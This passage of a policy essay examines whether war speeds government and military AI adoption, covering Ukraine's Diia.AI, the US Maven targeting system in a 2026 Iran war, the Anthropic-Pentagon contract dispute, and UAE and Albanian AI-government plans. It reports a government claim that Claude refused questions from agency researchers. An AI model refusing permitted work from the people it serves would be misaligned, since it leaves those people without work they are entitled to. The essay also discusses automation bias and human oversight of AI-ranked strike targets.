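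The pressure towards autonomy comes partly from Russia, which also uses AI to plan its drone and missile attacks. A Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters in April 2026 that AI could greatly reduce the time Russia needs to plan each strike. If attacks come faster, defenders have less time to consider each response.

### Martial law, elections and the anti-corruption agencies

Zelensky declared martial law on the day of the invasion, and parliament has repeatedly voted to extend it. Ukrainian law forbids national elections under martial law. Voters were due to choose a new parliament in October 2023 and a president in spring 2024, but both stayed in office. The government also suspended parties that it accused of ties to Russia, and the main television channels combined their news into a single broadcast. In some towns, military administrations appointed by the president took over the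 work of elected councils.

All these powers passed from elected councils, opposition parties and broadcasters to the president, his appointees and the generals. No AI system took part in these decisions.

The events of July 2025 show the limits of the president's power. On 22 July parliament passed a law that put the National Anti-Corruption Bureau and the specialised anti-corruption prosecutor under the control of the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates. Zelensky signed it the same day. Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities despite martial law, and the European Union, which Ukraine depends on for money, objected strongly. On 31 July parliament voted to restore the agencies' independence. That November the bureau's detectives searched the home of Andriy Yermak, the head of the president's office, and he resigned the same day.

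A year later, Zelensky's conflict with Fedorov showed the same mixture of concentrated power and public resistance. Fedorov, who had done the most to bring AI into the Ukrainian state, became defence minister in January 2026 and tried to reform a command system he considered Soviet. He lost his post in July after an ordinary political struggle with senior officers and the president's circle. His dismissal set off huge protests, according to The Straits Times' *Europe ‘seriously lagging’ on military AI* (2026), but his support fell when he called for wartime elections, which most Ukrainians oppose. He then started a defence company, and Diia.AI continued under his successors.

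AI and other software may still have strengthened the people in charge. Diia gives the government a direct channel to more than 24 million phones, and people can now manage their military records through it. A ministry that can find and notify a citizen in seconds is more powerful than one that has to send a letter. A future government could misuse that power, and the lack of an independent AI regulator makes misuse harder to detect. But this would strengthen existing offices, which is almost the opposite of replacing them with AI.

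### Ukraine and countries at peace

Estonia began digital government about 20 years before Ukraine and built much of it in peacetime. Since 2019 its social insurance agency has checked the population register for new births and offered the parents family benefits without waiting for an application. This is an "agentic state" in Fedorov's sense, although it relies on linked registers rather than a language model. Estonia has also worked since 2020 on Bürokratt, a network of AI assistants for public agencies, but they mostly answer questions. Ukraine has gone a little further by letting its assistant issue documents.

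Albania is a better comparison for Diia.AI, and it shows that a country does not need a war to build a government AI assistant or to make bold claims for it. In January 2025, eight months before the Ukrainian launch, Albania's government put an AI assistant called Diella on the national services portal to help people obtain official documents. Albania was at peace and had less experience of digital government than Estonia. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella minister responsible for public procurement, although the presidential decree made Rama answerable for its work.

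The timing of Diia.AI also suggests that the war was not the main cause. The assistant appeared three and a half years into the full-scale war, but only months after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash to developers. Governments everywhere gained access to cheap and capable language models at about the same time, and American agencies' use of generative AI grew ninefold in one year, before the war with Iran.

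The war probably still had some effect. The shortage of skilled staff gave ministers a strong reason to automate, foreign donors were willing to pay, and wartime services had attracted millions of people to Diia. The ministry also reported that Ukraine had risen 13 places in a year in Oxford Insights' ranking of governments' readiness for AI, so it was improving faster than many countries at peace. The ranking covers strategies and institutions as well as systems in use, so the rise may partly reflect Ukraine's skill at producing plans. The war may have brought Diia.AI forward by a year or two, but a digital ministry as ambitious as Fedorov's would probably have built it anyway.

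The case that war has sped the adoption of AI is much stronger for drones. Both armies launch thousands of them a day, and each side's jamming gives the other an immediate reason to install AI guidance. Countries at peace were developing similar weapons, but they had far less combat video and no units demanding improvements every week.

It is too early to know what will remain after the war. Claims for bombed houses will eventually end, but people will need certificates of income and residence as long as banks and schools require them. The ban on elections should end with martial law, but parliament and the president decide when that happens. British ministers likewise decided when the emergency that justified the identity card was over.

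## The US military in the 2026 Iran war

Ukraine is fighting for survival with limited means. The United States had far more money and computing power, and faced no threat of invasion, when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its planners used an AI system called Maven to find and rank targets. Most of that system was in place before the first strike, which matters in judging how much the war sped the adoption of AI.

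### An AI strategy written before the war

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" on 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the attack. The strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Military exercises that make no serious use of AI can lose funding.

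The Pentagon was using the language of war to speed up AI adoption in peacetime. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. The strategy's public text does not mention Iran. Hegseth justified the hurry by citing a race with rival powers and the speed of commercial AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) traces the strategy to a presidential order of April 2025 on military purchasing and to the government's AI plan of that July.

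| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Palantir begins to add Anthropic's language model, Claude, to Maven |
| Late 2025 | The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth issues the AI strategy |
| 28 February | The attack on Iran begins |
| 9 March | The Pentagon decides to make Maven a permanent programme |
| 1 May | The number of approved AI suppliers for the most secret networks rises from one to eight |
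| 5 June | President Trump signs National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 |

Three of these measures came after the war began, but the war did not necessarily cause them. Maven was already a large programme, with a contract ceiling of more than $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which reached a crisis the day before the attack, contributed at least as much as the war to the other two measures.

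### From sensor data to a strike order

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrow aim of training software to spot small signs of a threat in drone video. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress that analysts often spent 16-hour days watching the video themselves. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System, the program officers used in the Iran war, combines this image recognition with many other kinds of data on one map.

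Suppose a drone films a missile launcher. Software recognises it and draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Maven then shows the launcher on a map, together with radar readings, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources of data to its version of Maven by 2024.

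The launcher joins a list of targets. Commanders can sort the list by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank the targets by importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Another algorithm compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or missile that could attack the launcher, then recommends one. An officer chooses and orders the strike on the same screen. The system then reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

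Officers used to do this with eight or nine separate systems, copying information from one to the next by hand. With Maven, choosing a target is at step two on the scale of authority, because the software recommends a target and an officer decides. The order to strike is at step three, because it goes out only after someone approves it.

### What the language model added

Language models can read an intelligence report about the unit that operates a launcher and answer an officer's questions in ordinary English, whereas image recognition can only find the launcher in a video. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses satellite images, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. The models also look for patterns across thousands of objects that the image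 software has found. CSIS, which quotes Manson's interviews, says they can also help check whether the United States may share a piece of intelligence with an ally.

Claude suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise coordinates during planning for the attack on Iran, according to American press reports relayed by The Jerusalem Post. Suggesting targets is closer to the centre of military decision-making than summarising documents. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but this is one person's estimate.

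Claude may not have been the only model involved. Stanley said in a sworn statement that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had supported attacks on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. His statement was meant to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. CSIS, by contrast, describes Anthropic as the supplier of Maven's language model up to that time, and outsiders can't tell which model suggested which target.

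### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Central Command said American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and Stanley gave Congress the same total. These official figures count targets, although many reports call them strikes. The number of bombs and missiles may be higher because some targets need several.

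None of the totals shows how many targets Maven found, or how many the Americans would have hit without it. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison, which suggests that the United States managed about half as much in 2003 without such a system. A force's supply of available aircraft and missiles also limits how much it can attack in a day, however quickly its staff can pick targets.

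The gain in staff time is probably larger. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. An exercise is easier than a war, and the 20 may have relied on data that other people had prepared. But even if the gain in a real war is much smaller, a headquarters could run a campaign like this one with far fewer analysts.

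The war increased the use of Maven. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, for its article *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, that use rose from one month to the next by 38 per cent on unclassified networks and 89 per cent on classified ones. Palantir says the number of users had been doubling every six months for more than two years, which is about 12 per cent a month. The number of users and the amount of use are different measures, but a rise of 89 per cent in a month is well above that trend, so this is fairly good evidence that war speeds the adoption of AI.

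Other official figures are less helpful. The spokesperson said that peak daily use, measured in tokens, rose to about 45 times its earlier level (an increase of 4,425 per cent). Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and a few programs processing intelligence reports all day can use enormous numbers of them. Stanley told Congress that the number of users had risen fourfold and that Maven had more than 50,000. But Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025, so the total had grown only about two and a half times in a year. The fourfold rise may refer to a smaller group, such as the staff working on Iran.

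### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school, and that it had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

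Bloomberg later reported that staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called this account inaccurate, though he too thought human error likely and deferred to the final report. The two explanations overlap, because if an old map labels a school as part of a base, the software ranks it as a base, and an officer who trusts the ranking may approve it without looking at a recent photograph. The map was wrong before any AI used it, but a slower process might have given someone more chances to notice the error.

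This habit of accepting a computer's suggestion without checking it is called automation bias. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, worries that it could turn approval into a formality. The evidence to test this, such as how often officers rejected a target, is missing. Breaking Defense could not get specific examples of what Maven did in Iran, and the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor (2026).

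The number of targets is weak evidence of the time spent on each. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many officers work at once, and planners had probably chosen many of the buildings long before the war. Stanley claims that targeting now takes "seconds" instead of days, but doesn't separate the software's work from the officer's.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If the 50 people worked eight hours every day, each strike used to take more than five hours of work and now takes about 14 seconds. Sankar's company sells the software, and planning a strike is different from reviewing whether it is legal. But one person can't seriously check 1,000 targets in four hours, so if his figure is right, either other people check the targets later or nobody does.

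### Lavender and the 20 seconds

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that commentators quickly compared the Iran campaign with Israel's use of AI in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the best-known account of that use, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the Gaza war.

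According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. It then let officers use the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the whole list had the same error rate, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. Lacey's figure of 20 seconds apparently comes from one of these officers, who said he spent about that long on each target before a bombing. The main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters.

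The Israeli army rejected this description and said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Both sides agree that the system existed but disagree about how officers used it. The six officers were anonymous, and the 20-second figure describes one man's practice early in the war, not a measured average. But the army has not published the records that could disprove the officers' account.

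If the officers are right, Lavender was close to step four in practice. Maven's task in Iran was easier. The White House's list includes 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, and an analyst can confirm a radar station from a photograph more easily than a man's membership of an armed group. However, someone still has to look at a recent photograph.

### A million and a half users

The growth in users was even more striking in offices. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May 2026 that its AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). That is half of its three million military and civilian staff. Most of the increase came through GenAI.mil, which had gained more than 1.3 million users since late 2025. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil before the war,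 so the war can explain only part of this growth. Training has not kept pace, judging by Stanley's figures of 1.2 million users and just over 30,000 people trained.

Counting the decisions that take effect without anyone's approval would be a better measure of how much authority has moved to software than counting users, because people can use AI without giving it any authority. Suppose a major writes a paper on fuel stocks, asks a chatbot to shorten it, and sends it to a colonel for signature. She counts as a user, but the colonel has the same powers as before. If 1.5 million people use AI this way, the Pentagon may save a lot of time without changing who decides anything. By contrast, a missile battery that fires automatically at incoming rockets may need only three operators, yet its software makes life-and-death decisions.

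Pentagon staff had also deployed more than 60,000 AI agents by May, according to Stanley, who mentioned agents that search the federal legal code and answer questions about the law of armed conflict. These are at step one on the scale. The January strategy was more ambitious. One of its seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network, was to develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

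All seven projects were due to give a first demonstration within six months, by July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed this deadline and said nothing about the projects' status, though the demonstrations may have happened later or in secret. The Pentagon had waived its own rules, had plenty of money and had just used AI in a war, but it still did not show results on time. Kane and Chaudhry think that removing rules was necessary, but that the Pentagon also needs people who can test the models, train staff and write policy. Otherwise, they expect AI to stay in a few offices that adopted it early.

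Samuel Canter, who has worked as a staff officer in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, found in September 2026 that little office work was automated. Staff officers still make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices, much as they did in 1956. The software to automate much of this work already exists, but agencies lack shared guidance on where to use it. Canter wants more automation but warns that too much would weaken officers' judgement and break the chain of accountability for decisions.

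Staff work may have changed less than targeting because its results are harder to check. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath, but there is no similar way to check a paper on policy towards an ally, and several offices must agree to the paper before it can proceed.

Maven itself is spreading into this kind of work. By September it handled data on logistics, supplies, readiness and budgets, and it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The war had shown that planners needed a better way to match operations to the munitions they would have over the next 90 days. In this case, the war did lead to a new use of AI, though Maven replaced other computer programs, not offices.

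### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted that September on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human involvement. In his strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days, which left no room for either restriction.

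Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

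Anthropic and the Pentagon both said that people should stay in charge, but they disagreed about which people. Anthropic wanted a contract to guarantee human involvement in decisions to kill, while the Pentagon wanted officers and elected leaders, not a company, to decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to do the same. In early March Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. This label normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries, and it stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Meanwhile, Central Command was using Claude to choose targets in Iran.

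Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August and permanently blocked the first designation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" for its public statements, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

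On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate it. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought that the second law, like the first, required it.

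The war influenced this ruling. The law required Hegseth to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before he acted, and he had not done so. The judges excused this partly because the matter was urgent, noting that the war began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In the British identity card case of 1951, the judges also upheld the government's emergency powers but criticised how the police used them.

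Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

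### Replacing Claude, and Memorandum 11

The Pentagon missed its own end-of-August deadline for removing Claude. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using it in October for intelligence and for operations against Iran, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. A spokesperson then confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove such systems once they are built into others. Sankar said the change had not disrupted operations, and that Maven now used models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

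So the Pentagon could drop an AI supplier during a war, although doing so took more than seven months. It replaced Claude with other models rather than analysts. If a headquarters that had planned its work around a small team using Maven lost the system, it could not quickly find 2,000 trained people to do the same job, and would have to attack fewer targets or check them less carefully.

The dispute also explains much of what the Pentagon did next. Michael complained that the Pentagon had relied on a single AI company for its secret networks and promised this would never happen again. On 1 May, the Pentagon approved seven more companies. Kane and Chaudhry note that it did not add testing staff or lawyers to match.

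President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), extended the same approach to all national security agencies. It orders them to adopt AI faster and to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or restrict a system on which American forces depend. According to Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, links this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute. The clause gives the government more control over its AI systems, but it also removes an outside check, because a supplier that discovers misuse can no longer withdraw its product.

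The memorandum leaves legal responsibility with people. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for how their staff use AI, and the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office to ensure the systems are reliable and provides no money for this. They are right about the money, but the memorandum gives the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence 120 days to propose standard tests.

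It also told Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Because the directive is a policy and not a law, a defence secretary who wanted to move targeting from step three to step four could rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

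## The United Arab Emirates in 2026: a plan for AI-run government after attacks on data centres

Iran answered the American and Israeli attack by striking targets across the Gulf, including in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. On 1 March 2026 its drones hit two data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, all owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computers and storage. On 23 April, 53 days later, the UAE Cabinet announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years. Apart from the timing, most of the evidence suggests that the war did not cause the plan.

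### Why the backup failed

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others should keep running. The drones knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and in some places the fire-suppression systems caused water damage.

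Suppose a bank needs six servers to run its app. To survive the loss of one zone, it puts three servers in each of three zones. If one zone fails, the other six servers can do the work. If two zones fail, the bank has half the servers it needs, and it can't easily rent more because other customers want the last zone's spare machines too.

The bank may also be unable to update its data. Many databases keep a copy in each zone and accept a change only when two of the three copies confirm it, which keeps the copies consistent. With one copy left, the bank still has a record of every balance but can't process a payment.

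A copy in another region protects against this, but it costs more and the bank has to set it up in advance. AWS advised its customers to move their work out of the Middle East. AWS's nearest other region, Bahrain, had also just lost a zone.

### What stopped working, and for how long

The ride and delivery app Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and several large banks reported problems. Most of the known interruptions were short. Adevărul's *Atacurile cu drone paralizează serviciile bancare din Emirate*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, says that Emirates NBD's phone lines had trouble on Monday 2 March and worked again on Tuesday, and that the investment app Sarwa was back online that day. The same report quotes Careem's chief executive as saying that all its services were running. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and call centre for a time.

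The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* cautioned that the damage at AWS may not have caused the banks' problems. AWS said that government bodies relied on the affected services, but it did not name any government service that had failed. The strikes are therefore good evidence that a drone can interrupt commercial services, but weaker evidence that it can interrupt government services.

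Repairing the data centres was much harder than restoring the apps. In September AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of the UAE zones (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Some customers, presumably those without a usable copy elsewhere, lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

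Iran's Fars News Agency said the attackers chose the Bahrain site because of its suspected role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American armed forces run some of their software on AWS, including Claude for some intelligence tasks (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military work. Either way, a bank or ministry that uses the same cloud company as an army may be exposed to attacks by that army's enemies.

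### The plan of 23 April

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the plan after a Cabinet meeting. He said the government would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He called AI the government's "executive partner" and said it would support decisions, run operations, evaluate results and make improvements in real time.

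Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the project. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. The government will judge ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt the new methods.

In May the Cabinet told every ministry to form a team under its own minister, and approved training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Each team sets its own targets and indicators, according to the state news agency WAM's report *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). So ministers who will be judged on their speed also help to choose how to measure it. The government has given staff an incentive to take part by linking the training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews.

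Al Gergawi set out more targets at a retreat for 400 officials on 20 May, as WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) reported. He wanted the 80,000 trained employees to do the work of 800,000, and cited studies that found productivity gains of more than 40 per cent in some sectors. A 40 per cent gain would let 80,000 people do the work of 112,000, so his target requires a far larger gain than he gave evidence for.

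Another target was to improve the accuracy and quality of decisions by 100 per cent. If officials now get 80 out of 100 decisions right, they can't double the number of correct ones. They could halve their errors from 20 to 10, but that is a different target, and they would need a record of current errors to measure it.

The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November is meant to cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least half, and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 per cent, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The target in May was to make complex decisions ten times faster, which would cut the time by 90 per cent. The two time targets may cover different kinds of work, but the later one looks more achievable.

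### What "half" counts

The plan covers the federal government, not the separate governments of Abu Dhabi, Dubai and the other emirates, which run many local services. One team has to convert half of the federal services the public uses, and another has to convert half of the internal operations, such as human resources, finance, procurement and audit. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs each aim for 75 per cent, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

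The main announcements leave open whether officials will count services, transactions or decisions. The government reported 1,633 digital services and more than 308 million digital transactions over the past year. If officials count services, they could meet the target by converting the 817 least used, even if these accounted for very few of the transactions. If they count transactions, converting a few common renewals might be enough.

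It is also unclear how much an agent must do before a service counts. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that he thought 50 per cent was achievable if it meant "AI-assisted or AI-enabled services", mainly simple ones that many people use. He was much more doubtful about AI that decides complex matters by itself.

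The official wording has moved towards his easier definition. In April the aim was autonomous decision-making, and in May officials still spoke of models that make decisions independently. By November the target was to move half of government operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI". Translation from Arabic may explain some of the change. Even so, a service in which AI drafts a letter for an official could meet the November target but not the April one.

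### What the government had delivered by November

The April announcement describes step four on the scale of authority, not step five, because ministers would still set the rules and could change them. Most of the systems delivered so far are at lower steps.

In mid-May the taskforce was still working out what the project required, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). On 20 May the government launched its first four agents. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), one helps staff buy goods and services, another checks tax data, and a third finds information for employees who answer the public. These three support people who keep their existing jobs and powers. The fourth manages computer services, helps technicians solve problems, and may act on routine faults by itself.

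The ministry of cabinet affairs was also using about 140 AI assistants by that date. Many of them probably predated the plan, which was less than a month old.

On 2 September Sheikh Mohammed unveiled the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 assistants. They analyse proposed laws and policies, compare them with earlier Cabinet decisions and foreign practice, and make recommendations to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The advisor is at step two, but it is much closer to the centre of power than a tax agent. A minister without time to read a long bill may simply follow the recommendation, just as an officer may accept a target without checking it.

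That month officials also reported that the project's first phase was over. It had consisted of training staff, assessing services and choosing where to use AI first, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian account of a WAM report.

In November the government added FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents, and announced Mira, an assistant for the public. Mira will initially focus on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

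| System | Status in late November 2026 | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Half of government on agentic AI, as announced in April | Due by April 2028 | Four |
| Agents for procurement, tax audit and customer service | Launched in May 2026 | One or two |
| Agent for computer support | Launched in May 2026 | Possibly four for routine faults |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Unveiled in September 2026 | Two |
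| Mira | Due in March 2027 | Unclear until officials say who approves a permit |

After seven months, the government had built a platform, started a training programme and launched several advisory tools. This is quick for a government, but none of these systems is known to refuse a permit or impose a tax penalty without an official's involvement.

### Did the war cause the plan?

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate, had a similar plan before the war. It aimed to become the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. It announced the programme in January 2025 with a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and promised to automate all its government processes. In June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the federal Cabinet from January 2026.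 The Cabinet AI Advisor seems to continue that idea.

The UAE began preparing much earlier. Dubai started putting government services online in 2001, and the UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. Al Gergawi attributed the country's position in AI to the nine years of work since then.

No official gives the war as a reason for the plan in the main announcements from April to November. Officials say that agents will lower costs, raise productivity and speed up services. Al Gergawi also said AI would help the economy to reach 3 trillion dirhams, about $820 billion, by 2031. Prestige is another stated motive, and officials repeatedly stress that the UAE's government will be the first in the world to do this.

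In September, Sheikh Mohammed came closest to mentioning the war when he said, "We do not wait for the perfect conditions to continue delivering." He added that markets were operating at full capacity and that the UAE would not stop. He was probably trying to reassure investors after a difficult year. Even on that reading, the government went ahead with the plan despite the war rather than because of it.

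This silence is not conclusive, because a government that depends on foreign investors has good reason not to draw attention to its weaknesses. The war may have affected the date of the announcement or made ministers keener to show that the country was still modernising. Fifty-three days would also have been enough to write the April announcement, which gave a target and a taskforce but little detail. But given its earlier programmes, the UAE would probably have announced something similar in 2026 or 2027 without a war.

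### Who answers for a mistake

Al Gergawi insists that agentic AI "does not replace people". Huda Al Hashimi, who leads the strategy work, summed up the policy as "Human leads, AI enables" at a workshop in August, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Neither phrase makes clear who is responsible when an agent makes a wrong decision.

Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that governments should decide in advance which decisions software can make alone, which need human review and which people must make themselves. He was particularly worried about bias in a country with so many languages and cultures, and wanted the government to keep auditing its models after release.

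Mistakes about work permits could be serious because most people in the UAE are foreigners, and many can stay only as long as they have a job and a valid permit. Suppose an AI agent confuses two engineers with similar names and rejects one's renewal because of the other's unpaid fine. Before his permit expires, he needs to know that software made the decision, what data it used, and which official can reverse it. Courts in the UAE can annul unlawful official decisions, but the case may not finish in time.

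The government has begun to deal with such questions in health care. In May the Cabinet ordered the drafting of a law on medical AI that will cover legal liability and patients' rights. The announcements of the wider plan include no equivalent law for permits, taxes or benefits.

Public pressure is also a weaker safeguard in the UAE than in England, where angry students forced ministers to withdraw the exam formula in 2020. The UAE bans political parties and severely restricts protest. The rulers appoint half of the 40 members of its Federal National Council, which can discuss laws but cannot block them. The ruling families and their ministers do not depend for their authority on the clerks whose work the agents would do, and if the plan succeeds, they will probably have faster tools and closer control over the administration.

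### Albania's AI minister

Albania went further than the UAE, at least in name, by making an AI assistant a minister in peacetime. When Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed the assistant, Diella, in September 2025, he promised that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100 per cent" free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

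Diella's legal status is well below that of a minister. Albania's president appoints each minister by decree on the prime minister's proposal, and the constitution limits the post to people who could sit in parliament, which a program can't do. The decree on Diella left the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for its work. Diella can't sign a contract in its own right or be voted out.

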